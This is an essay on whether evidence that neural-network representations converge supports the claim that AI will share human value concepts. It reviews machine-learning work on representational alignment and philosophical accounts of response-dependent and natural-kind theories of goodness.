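# Response-dependent evaluative concepts and the limits of convergence arguments

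## The convergence argument and the question it leaves open about values

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numerical settings to improve its outputs. Its builders do not normally specify its internal categories, but networks with different designs, training data and tasks come to sort things in ways that partly resemble one another and the way humans do. Some people infer from this that advanced AI will share human concepts, including concepts of value such as good, fair and cruel.

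This inference is the convergence argument. In steps, it runs:

1. Different networks form similar representations of the same things.
2. The likeliest cause is the structure of the world, which all of them learn about.
3. Humans learn from the same world.
4. So advanced AI will share human concepts, concepts of value included.

Sharing a concept here means only sorting cases as people do. A system could distinguish cruel acts from merely strict ones very accurately without caring about the difference. The first two steps of the argument come from machine-learning research. Most of the doubt concerns the fourth step, which goes well beyond that research.

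### What it means for two networks to be similar

A network represents each input as a list of numbers. In an example from *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), a language model's list for "cat" is closer to its list for "kitten" than to its list for "truck". The individual numbers mean nothing on their own, and training the same network twice from different random starting points produces two different lists for "cat". The position of "cat" relative to everything else carries over, so researchers compare networks by checking which items each one places close together.

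The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, from 0 to 1. Suppose one network gets only photographs of a cat, a kitten, a dog, a fox, a truck and a bus, and another gets only their captions. For the cat, the image network's two nearest neighbours might be the kitten and the fox, whose outlines resemble the cat's. The text network's might be the kitten and the dog, since people write about all three as pets. The networks share one neighbour out of two, so the cat scores 0.5, and the scores for all six items are then averaged. Picking two neighbours at random from the other five would give 0.4 on average, so agreement in such a small collection proves little. With ten neighbours and about a thousand items, the chance level drops to about 0.01.

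### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known statement of the idea is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). They compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well across many tasks resembled each other closely, while weak ones varied more. They then compared image networks with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the image networks. They hypothesise that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks recover something of the reality that casts them.

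Huh and colleagues offered three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which further reduces the number of representations they are likely to learn.

They also gave a proof for an idealised world, one that consists of distinct events, each with exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network that learns which observations tend to occur close together can end up with representations *f* such that

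f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

The left side is the similarity between the representations of *a* and *b*. The right side measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. Since every picture matches one event and one description, the right side is the same for pictures as for words, and both networks arrive at the same table of similarities.

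The one-to-one assumption is strong, as its proposers acknowledge. Many pictures fit one sentence, and some sentences have no obvious picture. Their example of the latter, "I believe in the freedom of speech", expresses a value. They reported that agreement between image and language networks reached only 0.16 out of 1, and left open whether this score reflects strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

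Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share structure but reject this explanation of it. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have nearly the same neighbours, including the words for serpent and monster, though dragons don't exist. On their account, the shared structure comes through people, whose texts, pictures and recordings carry patterns of human experience that the networks learn. If they are right, step 2 needs rewording, because the cause is then the world as humans experience and record it. Convergence of that kind might well extend to values, but only because the data reflect human experience.

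### How much agreement survives closer measurement

Two years later, several groups rechecked the results. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which size alone can raise a similarity score. Wider networks use longer lists of numbers, and on many measures long lists look alike by chance when there are few test items. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. The remedy, calibration, is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, repeat the whole comparison many times, and count only the similarity that exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

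The correlation between neighbourhood agreement and the language models' ability stayed near 0.85. The correlation weakened more for global agreement, which requires the entire pattern of similarities to match. On one standard global measure, centred kernel alignment, it fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, and present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

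Even the neighbourhood result may show only rough agreement. The original test used 1,024 captioned pictures, and with so few, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For a photograph of a car, an image network may now find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose, so the neighbours differ even though both are sensible. The image-text score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs of networks in the same medium stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between image and text held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to one item in every hundred.

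*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction, between which items a network links and how far apart it places them. The paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect every item in a collection. Agreement on these links remained after calibration, but it weakened when the distances also had to match.

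In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to all three in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that the calibration itself can remove the global trend. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best match over all layers. The chance level of that best match can rise with the size of the network, so the correction may lower the scores of the largest models most. In LLaMA-1, a family of language models, the correction turned a size trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, but the test covered only three sizes, so these figures are better as an illustration of what the method can do than as a measurement of a real trend. In another family, a different way of normalising the numbers was enough to reverse the trend. With the layers fixed in advance, the trend kept its sign in all four families tested. Shi and colleagues conclude that the question of global convergence remains open. They also attribute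 the collapse in larger collections at least partly to the finer scale of the test, and they found that about 88% of the shared links in the spanning trees were nearest-neighbour links.

Step 1 is therefore well supported for broad categories, but for finer distinctions it depends on a choice of measure that specialists still dispute. Those finer distinctions may matter most for values. A strict punishment and a cruel one, for example, fall in the same broad category, and the tests on captioned pictures were not designed to detect differences of that kind.

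### From similar networks to shared human concepts

There is some direct evidence that the human brain takes part in the convergence. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared vision networks with brain scans of people viewing the same natural images. As performance rose, the networks became more similar to each other and to human visual cortex. This supports step 3 for sight, but not for evaluative judgments, such as judging an act to be unfair.

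Similarity between representations also doesn't determine what they are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, so it could represent either dogs alone or both dogs and badly lit horses. A match between two networks doesn't show which, since both may respond to the same mixture. Similarly for values, a state that responds to descriptions of cruelty might represent cruelty, a victim's suffering, or the sort of passage in which people express outrage. To determine which, Landau and Keren would look at what the rest of the system does with the state.

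Agreement between machines also does not guarantee agreement with people. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that two systems converge on a distinction that no human description adequately captures. Freiesleben (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* and thought that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

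Several writers have nonetheless applied the argument to values. *Alignment By Default* begins with the example of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain the trees without representing them separately, yet real neural networks often have a simple internal signal for "tree". The essay explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, which is roughly a summary that many different learners would find useful for prediction. It then suggests that humans have values much as trees have branching patterns, and estimates a 70% or so chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. This argument relies from the start on the system having a model of humans.

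*Representing Beauty* (2025) gives beauty a central place in the shared space of representations, partly because beauty matters to human beings. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI could absorb moral values from human data. It adds that convergent evolution might produce suitable values even if moral realism (the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes) is false. This second proposal depends on similar pressures acting on different agents, and similar representations of dogs and cars are not evidence for or against such pressures.

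### What kind of concept is a value concept?

Some concepts pick out natural kinds, which are groups of things that share properties for a common underlying reason, no matter who does the grouping. Gold is a natural kind because all gold has the same atomic structure, which explains why one piece behaves like another. Any learner that needs to predict how metals behave therefore has a reason to find the category.

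Warmth as we feel it depends partly on the perceiver. Ramidi and Scharp recall an experiment of John Locke's in which someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then both in water at room temperature. The same water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Philosophers call felt warmth a secondary quality, meaning an object's power to produce a certain experience in perceivers. Colour is the traditional example.

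Response-dependence is a broader notion. A concept is response-dependent if the responses of certain subjects in certain conditions at least partly determine when it correctly applies. "Disgusting" seems to work like this. A chemist could list every molecule in a ripe cheese but would still need to know how people react to it to tell whether it is disgusting. On the usual formula, the response schema, x is M if and only if subjects S would have response R to x in conditions C. What the schema implies depends heavily on which subjects, responses and conditions one specifies.

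Value concepts can be thin or thick. Thin concepts only evaluate. Calling a holiday good praises it without saying what it was like. Thick concepts seem to describe and evaluate at once. Calling a remark cruel condemns it and also conveys something about the hurt it caused or was meant to cause.

### The objection

If value concepts resemble "gold", step 4 has a chance. If they resemble "disgusting", it faces an objection:

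1. Concepts of value depend on the responses of some group of subjects.
2. A learner cannot read such a concept off the world without the responders. It has to model the subjects whose responses settle the cases.
3. So convergence on trees and dogs, which a learner can find without modelling anyone's responses, says little about convergence on cruelty.

The objection is that a good model of everything except people would not by itself give an AI the concept "cruel". An AI could still learn what the word means by studying people, who are also part of the world.

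Colour shows how hard the second premise is to test. Huh and colleagues found that the layout of colours a language model learns from text roughly matches human perception, and that the way colours occur together in photographs yields roughly the same layout. The photographs contained no reports of what anyone saw, but human vision had already shaped them, because engineers design cameras for human eyes and people chose what to photograph.

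Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different parts of the dispute.

| Kind of evidence | The claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of one network with another | Step 1: networks form similar representations |
| Comparisons across data that people did and did not shape | Step 2: the world is the cause |
| Comparisons of networks with human brains and judgements | Step 3: humans learn from the same world |
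| Philosophical theories and thought experiments about value words | Premise 1: value concepts depend on responses |
| People and machines that predict responses they do not have | Premise 2: a learner needs the responders |

Findings about moral categories in language models are especially easy to misinterpret. Researchers often obtain them by fitting a simple function, called a readout, to a network's internal activity to predict something such as human ratings. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that the internal arrangement of moral categories is comparable across two types of architecture and stable from one to seven billion parameters, though what the categories have in common might be emotional charge in general. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a basic Llama model aligned strongly with fairness and loyalty,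 while the emphasis shifted to care and sanctity in the version further trained to follow instructions. All these models learned from human-written text full of praise and blame, so agreement among them shows that a learner can pick up value concepts when the responders' own words are in the data, but not that it would find those concepts without them.

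## How a concept can depend on human responses

Whether a learner could recognise cruelty without studying people depends on how people's responses enter into the concept. Philosophers have proposed many accounts of this, and most of them are ways of filling in the response schema:

x is M if and only if subjects S would have response R to x in conditions C.

M stands for a concept such as "red", "funny" or "wrong". Philosophers who use the schema usually add that its two sides match necessarily, or that anyone who understands the concept can know a priori (without checking cases) that they match. The word "would" matters because a joke that nobody has heard is already funny if people would laugh at it, and it stays funny when a headache keeps a listener from laughing.

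### Subjects, responses and conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives a deliberately absurd example that fits the schema as well as any serious proposal does: an action is wrong if and only if J. Edgar Hoover, the former head of the FBI, would snicker at it first thing in the morning.

S is the group whose responses count. It might contain people as they are, people who are better informed or think more clearly, or people who are already good. Many philosophers write "we", which could mean all humans, the speaker's community, or only those who would react as the speaker does.

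R is the response. For colours it is a visual experience, and for values it might be an emotion, a desire or a judgement. A moral concept rarely goes with just one emotion. On Jesse Prinz's account, blame covers a range of emotions, including disgust at someone else's violation of what people see as the natural order and shame at one's own. Crispin Wright prefers to treat R as a judgement, because he thinks that a person with no concept of the funny couldn't be amused. David Lewis objected that if valuing something were only believing something about it, there would be no conceptual reason for valuing to be a favourable attitude. People can judge an insult cruel while feeling nothing, so a study that collects ratings and a study that measures emotions may be testing different versions of the schema.

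C is the set of conditions in which the response counts. Daylight and working eyes are the usual choice for colours. For values, philosophers have suggested attentiveness, full information, vivid imagination and perfect rationality.

### Why the conditions cannot be "whatever it takes"

If C could be whatever conditions make people get the answer right, every concept would count as response-dependent. The encyclopedia gives the example of a circle. A shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circles, in perfect conditions for detecting circles, would believe it to be circular. We can know that this is true without looking at any shapes, but hoops were round before anyone looked at them. The statement is guaranteed to hold only because it stipulates perfect detectors and perfect conditions, and one could do the same for gold or prime numbers.

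The conditions must therefore be described without saying that people in them judge correctly. In *Response-Dependence*, Yates (2008) sets out a test based on this requirement. One example is "x is square if and only if it would look square to statistically normal people who see it in good light and in plain view". This may well be true, but we know it only from experience of how human eyesight works. If the matching statement about "red" can still be known a priori once normal conditions are properly described, then arguably people's responses determine what is red but only reflect what is square. Wright made this contrast one of his tests of objectivity.

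An account of a concept can repeat the word it explains without being circular. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, considers the claim that something is funny if and only if observers in suitable conditions would find it funny. "Funny" appears twice, but the claim is still informative because people show that they find something funny by smiling and laughing. The account would fail if the suitable conditions included a sense of the comic, since that is what it is supposed to explain.

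### Hutcheson and Hume on colours

The comparison between values and colours goes back to the eighteenth century. Francis Hutcheson wrote in 1728 that colours, sounds, tastes and smells are perceptions in our minds that do not resemble any quality in the object, and he put moral approval in the same group. David Hume agreed that vice and virtue "may be compared to sounds, colours, heat and cold".

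Hume can be read as a projectivist, who holds that vice exists only in the mind of the person who condemns it and that we wrongly treat it as a feature of the act. But he also equated virtue with "the power of producing love or pride", which is closer to John Locke's view that secondary qualities are powers objects really have. On the projectivist reading, the act contains no vice for a learner to detect. If vice is instead a real power of the act, a learner who knew enough about human psychology could predict which acts have it.

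One reason to take the second reading seriously is shapelessness, the thesis that the things an evaluative concept covers have nothing in common that can be stated in non-evaluative terms. Lying, polluting and insulting, for example, have little in common except that people disapprove of them.

### Johnston's term and two explanations of the schema

Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependent" in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). His definition leaves open why the schema holds for such concepts, and Pettit distinguishes two explanations in *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005).

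On one view, which Johnston explored, redness is itself a disposition. To be red is to have some feature or other that makes things look red in suitable conditions. On another view, which Pettit prefers, "red" names an ordinary physical property, perhaps a particular pattern of reflected light. People's responses explain only why the word came to stand for that property. Speakers relied on how things looked when they learned the word, and they corrected for bad light or poor eyesight when they disagreed.

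Johnston himself came to doubt that many everyday concepts fit the dispositional explanation. We want to say that a tomato is disposed to look red because it is red. But if being red just is being disposed to look red, this means that the tomato is disposed to look red because it is disposed to look red, which explains nothing. Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied by distinguishing the question of what feature of the tomato gives it this disposition from the question of why it looks red on a particular occasion. The disposition is a poor answer to the first question but a possible answer to the second, much as fragility might explain why a glass broke when it fell. Yates is less confident, since some philosophers deny that dispositions cause anything.

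If Pettit is right about "red", scientists with no colour vision could measure the property that the word names, though they might still have to study people to find out which measurable property it is. A similar account of "cruel" would allow an AI to represent cruelty without any model of human reactions, but it would give the AI no reason to single that property out.

### Lewis on what we would value

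David Lewis gives the most fully worked-out account in which R is a desire. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), a reprint of his symposium paper, defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. What counts as a value then depends largely on what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006) illustrates this with his own smoking. He loved cigarettes and often wanted one, but he also wanted to stop wanting them, so he desired to smoke but did not value smoking.

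Conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing being valued. To find out whether life in a monastery is good, she would have to imagine the early mornings, the silence and the company as vividly as possible, and then see whether she wanted to want that life. Like Lewis, López de Sa does not require her to know all the relevant facts, because he thinks such knowledge matters for weighing values against each other and not for determining what they are.

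In López de Sa's version of the theory, "we" refers to the people who are disposed to value the thing in question exactly as the speaker is. The group therefore changes with the speaker and with the question at issue.

Lewis wanted the theory to explain why values move people. If something is a value, and Anna is one of "us" and in ideal conditions, she will value it. If she desires as she wants to desire, she will also desire it, and if no stronger desire competes, she will pursue it. Lewis called this a "multifariously iffy connection", and thought that nothing less iffy would be credible. He was less comfortable with the idea that different things would have been good if different things had appealed to us. He said that his theory doesn't quite imply this, but that it "comes too close for comfort".

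Michael Smith's paper in the same symposium specifies C as good reasoning. On his account, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. His example of such a principle is that relieving someone's pain is desirable if one can do it, at least other things being equal. If no such principles are valid, all judgements that an act is right are strictly speaking false, unless we revise the concept.

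Jaffro doubts that one can say what a fully rational person would want without relying on moral views. He imagines that he hates his neighbour's many garden dwarfs. A fully rational person would want him to say nothing about them, perhaps because the neighbour has a right to decorate his own garden, because the remark would hurt, or because they have to go on living side by side. Each explanation relies on a different view of how to behave. Jaffro accepts that this is no objection to philosophers who, like Smith, are content to build on moral views. But it means that nobody could work out the responses of Smith's ideal agents from psychology alone.

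### Causing a response and meriting it

Laughing gas can make an audience laugh at a comedian's jokes without making the jokes any funnier. John McDowell and David Wiggins build this difference between causing a response and meriting it into the schema. On their version, an act is wrong if and only if it merits disapproval, whether or not anyone disapproves.

McDowell proposed in 1985 that values resemble colours, in that neither exists independently of human sensibility, though both exist independently of any particular experience of them. But he thought values differ from colours because they go with responses that are, as he puts it in *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), "not merely elicited but merited". The object has to give people a reason to respond, and they have to respond because they recognise that reason.

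This version allows a whole community to be mistaken. In a 2006 passage that reappears in *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and ‘Des Cannibales’*, Wiggins denies that taking man as the measure of morality makes moral verdicts a matter of stipulation. The merit version also makes sense of disagreement. A utilitarian judges a lie by its effects on people's welfare and a Kantian judges it by duty, but both may fully understand the word "wrong". On Wiggins's view, they disagree about whether the lie merits disapproval. If "wrong" simply expressed the concept of some natural property, one of them would have to be confused about that concept.

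The obvious objection is that the account is circular. If we say, as seems natural, that the wrong acts are the ones that merit moral disapproval, the account reduces to the claim that an act is wrong if and only if it is wrong. "Merits" also seems to bring back "whatever it takes". A shape is round if and only if it merits the judgement that it is round, but this doesn't show whether roundness depends on judges.

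Wiggins accepts the circle but thinks it is harmless, because he never meant to define value in other terms. On this "no priority" view, neither the property nor the response comes first. The funny and our amusement are, in his phrase, "made for one another", and we understand each through the other. "Buy" and "sell" are perhaps a similar pair. Nobody learns what selling is first and then works out what buying is from it, but an account of how the two fit together can still be informative.

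This is a good answer to the charge that the account is empty, but it does not address the example of the circle drawn on paper. Roundness can be defined without mentioning anyone's judgement: every point on the edge is the same distance from the centre. If "cruel" had a definition like that, the merited response would not be essential to the concept. The no-priority view therefore needs the further claim that "cruel" has no such definition, and so depends on something like shapelessness.

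Yates defends other circular versions, such as "x is good if and only if people would judge it good", on the grounds that the second "good" only identifies a psychological state, so the account doesn't presuppose that anything is good. This defense doesn't work for accounts that use "merits", because that word describes a relation between the response and the act. Even complete information about the judge's psychology wouldn't let us determine whether the response is deserved.

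### Tying the schema to present responses

Suppose that good things are those that normal people would approve of. If everyone came to approve of cruelty to animals overnight, cruelty to animals would become good. Simon Blackburn finds this absurd, and says that everyone would have "deteriorated".

The standard repair is to add the word "actual", so that x is good if and only if normal people, as they actually are, would approve of it. Strictly speaking, "actual" contrasts the real world with imagined ones, but in stories about change it is used to mean "present". Yates gives an example with colours, in which surgery makes everyone see green where they used to see red, and red where they used to see green. A definition of colour without "actual" implies that post boxes turn green although nobody has repainted them, while a definition with it implies that they stay red and only look green.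 Philosophers call definitions with this addition rigid and those without it flexible.

Peter Railton thinks a rigid version rules out some changes in value that make sense. Suppose people in the future reproduce by cloning and no longer attach moral importance to kinship. Ed is a clone of Ethan, though neither knows it, and they share a taxi with a stranger called Bill. Ed would get more out of talking to Bill than to Ethan. Judged by our present responses, it may be better for Ed to talk to Ethan because they are related, but from Ed's own point of view Bill is the better choice. Railton concludes that "good" works like "bitter", where the same thing can be bitter for one person and sweet for another. The drawback is that cruelty to animals then counts as good for any population that approves of it.

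Sean Holland rejects both options. He argues against the rigid one with an example of two communities, one of which approves only of acts done from duty and the other only of acts with good consequences. If each ties "good" to its own responses, the word means something different in each. When one calls an act good and the other denies it, they are then not disagreeing, although they certainly seem to be. The example is a variant of Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment about a community whose moral words are governed by different natural properties from ours.

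Mark LeBar replied by asking whether the difference in temperament between the communities justifies the difference in their judgements. If it doesn't, one community's judgements are unjustified and need not trouble the other. If it does, people with other temperaments can have good reasons for other judgements, and it would be chauvinistic to insist that values depend on ours. This is a fair reply, but it relies on a notion of justified judgements that we cannot get by counting reactions.

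### López de Sa's dilemma and Cuneo's objection

López de Sa argues that values are flexible. If our sense of humour changed completely, he thinks, we would not insist that *The Simpsons* was still funny. His moral example is a lie that his friend Santi told him. He values the lie, but thinks it would not have been good if he had had a stricter temperament and not valued it. He admits that his argument rests on intuitions that many people say they don't share. Those intuitions may also depend largely on the example. A friend's lie favours his view, but Blackburn's example of cruelty to animals gives many people the opposite intuition.

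In a companion paper, López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, turns the distinction between rigid and flexible versions against McDowell. The background is J. L. Mackie's argument that objective values would be very strange things, because an objective good would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. McDowell had answered that the comparison with colours makes the link to motivation unmysterious. López de Sa replies that this depends on how McDowell fills in "we":

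- On a rigid version, values are real, but people could have been left cold by what is in fact good. The link with motivation is then a lucky accident, and Mackie's point stands.
- On a flexible version, the link is necessary, but what is good varies with our dispositions, so McDowell no longer has the realism he set out to defend.

McDowell accepts the rigid version and thinks it answers Mackie. Mackie's target was the idea that values move anyone who recognises them, and nobody claims that they move people who can't recognise them. "We, as we are" includes the abilities we need to recognise reasons. The fact that we might have lacked those abilities is no more a threat to values than the fact that our eyes might not have been sensitive to wavelengths of light is a threat to colours.

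The reply answers the objection as López de Sa states it, but makes the schema less useful to an outsider. Someone who wanted to use the schema to find out what is good would first have to know who can recognise good things.

Terence Cuneo also rejects McDowell's proposal, though in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?* (2001) he finds several of the well-known objections to it inconclusive. He recommends that moral realists treat moral qualities as primary qualities, which do not consist in a power to affect us. In one argument that Jaffro quotes, Cuneo says that a necessary link between what ideal agents judge and what they want would not explain the link between judgment and motivation in ordinary virtuous people, who are neither ideal nor in ideal conditions.

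Smith answers that a woman who believes she would want to keep a promise if she were fully rational, but doesn't want to keep it, has less coherent attitudes than she would if she wanted to. Jaffro finds this too weak, because people aim at coherence and often fail to achieve it. McDowell is in a better position, since his account doesn't need ideal agents. Weakness of will aside, the link he defends holds for anyone who recognises the value, and ordinary people often recognise it. But a philosopher who regards values as primary qualities might well say the same about recognition, so this point protects McDowell's view without showing that it is better than Cuneo's.

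### Ten judges and one act

An example shows how much the versions can differ. A nurse refuses to give a painkiller to a patient who is begging for one. Of ten people who hear about it, seven disapprove. None of them knows that the painkiller would have reacted dangerously with the patient's other medicine, or that the nurse could easily have explained this and didn't bother. If they knew all the facts, three of the seven would stop disapproving, leaving four who still did. Some years later, a drug in the water supply dulls everyone's reaction to other people's pain, and only two of the ten still disapprove. Suppose that this drug can remove disapproval but never create it, and that an act is wrong when a majority, six or more, would disapprove.

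| Version | Count before the drug | Verdict | Count after the drug | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual responses | 7 | Wrong | 2 | Not wrong |
| Informed responses | 4 | Not wrong | 4 at most | Not wrong |
| Tied to responses before the drug | 7 | Wrong | 7 | Wrong |
| Merited responses | Does not settle it | Open | Does not settle it | Open |

On the actual-response version, the drug makes the refusal acceptable, which illustrates Blackburn's complaint. The version tied to present responses avoids this, but it also preserves judgments that rest on ignorance. Suppose a newspaper had printed the whole story and disapproval had fallen from seven to four as a result. The act would still count as wrong, because the formula doesn't distinguish learning the facts from taking a drug. McDowell insists that a rigid version must leave room for our view of values to be a work in progress, and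 a simple tie to today's reactions doesn't. A combined version could count what the judges, as they were before the drug, would think if they knew everything. That count would be four both before and after the drug, so the act would not be wrong.

"Present" also depends on who is speaking. If judges born after the drug tie "wrong" to their own responses, the relevant count is two and the act is not wrong in their sense. As Holland objected, they and the earlier judges would then mean different things by "wrong", so they would not be disagreeing about the act.

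The verdict depends on the threshold as much as on the version, and the schema doesn't set the threshold. If four out of ten were enough, the informed judges would condemn the nurse, but no count in the table would meet a requirement of unanimity. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) treats the failure of people's dispositions to converge as a recurring problem for theories of this type and explores a relativist solution. On a relativist reading of the example, the refusal could be wrong relative to the four informed judges who disapprove and not wrong relative to the other six, with no majority needed.

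On the merit version, all three counts are at most evidence. The four informed judges may be right that a frightened patient deserved an explanation, even if the other six are unmoved. Settling the matter requires asking whether the nurse's silence merits disapproval, which is a moral question.

### What a learner would have to find out

The example also shows how much learning a value concept depends on the version. On the actual-response version, a learner needs to know people's average reactions, which it can read directly from surveys if the samples are fair and people report honestly. If the concept is tied to present reactions, the learner also has to record when the survey took place and ignore later surveys.

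On the informed-response version, a learner needs to know how people would react after reflection. Surveys can show only part of this. Researchers can explain the nurse's reasons to people and ask them again, but nobody has ever known every relevant fact or imagined every side of a case, so the learner also needs a model of how people change their minds. The model has to distinguish changes caused by better understanding from changes caused by something like the drug.

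On the merit version, a learner has to find out which reactions people's acts deserve. Surveys help only if the respondents are good judges, and the learner must first make some evaluative judgements of its own to identify good judges.

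## Whether goodness could be a natural kind

In every account so far, people's responses help to determine what is good. Naturalist moral realists deny this. They think good things have something in common whether or not anyone approves of them, and that people learn what it is by experience, as they learned about gold and measles. If they are right, a learner could study goodness without first deciding whose reactions count. The best-known version of the view is Richard Boyd's, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988).

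### Kinds held together by a mechanism

If every natural kind were like gold, the idea would look hopeless. All gold atoms have 79 protons, and nobody expects to find a formula like that for goodness. Boyd's answer is that many kinds that scientists rely on have no such formula. His main example is biological species. In the case of wolves, it works like this:

1. Certain features tend to occur together. Most wolves have long legs and thick fur, live in packs and howl.
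2. Something keeps the features together. Wolves breed with one another, which spreads the same genes through the population. Some of the features also support each other, as stamina and hunting in packs do.
3. The clustering makes the kind useful. Someone who has seen only the tracks can predict a good deal about the animal that made them.
4. The clustering is imperfect. A wolf with three legs that lives alone is still a wolf.
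5. Some cases have no right answer. While one species is splitting into two, there are populations in between that belong clearly to neither. A sharper definition would only hide the fact that species change gradually.

Boyd calls a kind like this a homeostatic property cluster. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady, and interbreeding similarly keeps the features of wolves steady. Boyd (1991) explains in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that both the features and the mechanism belong to the definition of the kind. Research is needed to find out which of them matter and how much.

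A natural kind can have blurred edges, but it must help with prediction or explanation. Boyd contrasts genes with fish forks. If biologists defined "gene" however they liked, their predictions would fail, but hardly anything depends on where we draw the line between fish forks and other forks. Many concepts are only partly conventional. For example, whether two people are legally married in New York State depends partly on their consent, a psychological fact, and partly on who counts as properly ordained clergy, which is largely a matter of convention.

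### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster too. People need food, health, friendship, work with others, some control over their own lives, and chances to play and enjoy art. Whatever satisfies these needs is a human good. In moderation, the goods support one another. Someone with close friends is more likely to get help when she falls ill, and good health makes it easier to keep up with friends. Social arrangements such as democracy, education and ordinary courtesy also help the goods occur together. On this account, goodness consists of the goods plus the mechanisms that unite them. An act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or strengthens the mechanisms.

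On Boyd's view, we would assess the nurse's unexplained refusal to give a painkiller by investigating how such refusals affect patients' trust, health and peace of mind. The number of people who disapprove does not matter. A drug that dulled their disapproval would not make the refusal any better, though it might do harm of its own if it made people slower to help each other. A whole community can therefore be wrong about what is good, and we can say so without McDowell's notion of a response that an act merits.

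On Boyd's account, if two important goods conflict and the mechanisms that usually reconcile them have broken down, there may be no fact about which option is better. Critics often cite unanswerable moral questions as evidence that there are no moral facts at all. Boyd replies that we should expect some unanswerable questions about any complicated kind, including species.

A more awkward feature of the cluster is that people have made much of it themselves. The philosopher Ian Hacking objected to treating social categories as natural kinds because classifying people changes how they behave, which makes the categories partly our own doing. Boyd accepts that our theories and classifications affect society, often profoundly, but insists that they do so only through ordinary causes. If a newspaper calls a town unfriendly, the town may become lonelier because visitors stay away, but the label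 alone does not make it lonelier.

This distinction also separates Boyd's view from response-dependence. On his view, human responses such as the affection involved in friendship are part of goodness, but nobody's approval determines whether friendship is good. To understand Boyd's cluster, a learner would have to know a great deal about human feelings, as one part of human life among others, without assuming that anyone's feelings determine what is good.

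### How a word comes to stand for a kind

Boyd uses a causal theory of reference to explain how "good" could refer to a natural kind. On this theory, words come to stand for things through causal contact with them. Roughly, a word refers to a kind if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. These processes usually include ways of recognising the easy cases, the passing on of roughly correct beliefs, and deference to experts. When a kind affects our use of a word in these ways, Boyd says that it regulates that use.

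People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew about molecules. They could recognise most samples, and what they said about water gradually became more accurate because they kept drinking, boiling and measuring it. In the same way, two societies with very different ideas about goodness could be talking about the same property. Boyd uses this to answer the objection that moral disagreement between cultures shows there is no common subject. It also helps him answer G. E. Moore's argument that "good" cannot mean the same as any natural description, since it remains an open question whether anything that fits the description is good. Even if Moore is right about meaning, goodness could still be a natural property, just as water is H2O although "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning.

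### Health as a model for goodness

Boyd mentions health as an almost perfect example of a cluster. Paul Bloomfield centres his own theory on health in *Of Goodness and Healthiness* (1997), where he argues that goodness is real in the same way and to the same degree as health.

Health depends on what sort of creature one is. Grass is healthy food for cows and not for people, and extra iron is good for someone with anaemia but not for someone without it. Yet health does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. If everyone agreed to change the rules of table manners, a rude guest could become polite, but no agreement could make a man having a heart attack healthy. Bloomfield adds that our ancestors had to be healthy enough to have children long before any of them could judge who was healthy, so the difference between healthy and unhealthy cannot have come from their judgements.

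If Bloomfield is right, goodness depends on what human beings are, including what they need and what damages them, but not on what they approve of. A learner would then have to study human nature, a third option between human reactions and a kind like gold that has nothing special to do with people. Someone who had never heard a moral opinion might in principle discover a good deal about goodness by studying people as a doctor does.

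Bloomfield thinks we learn to judge character much as doctors learn to judge health. Doctors can't see health under a microscope. They learn to recognise it by its signs, and experienced doctors often do so without being able to explain how. Burning a cat for fun is a sign that something is wrong with a person, much as getting out of breath on one flight of stairs is a sign of a bad heart.

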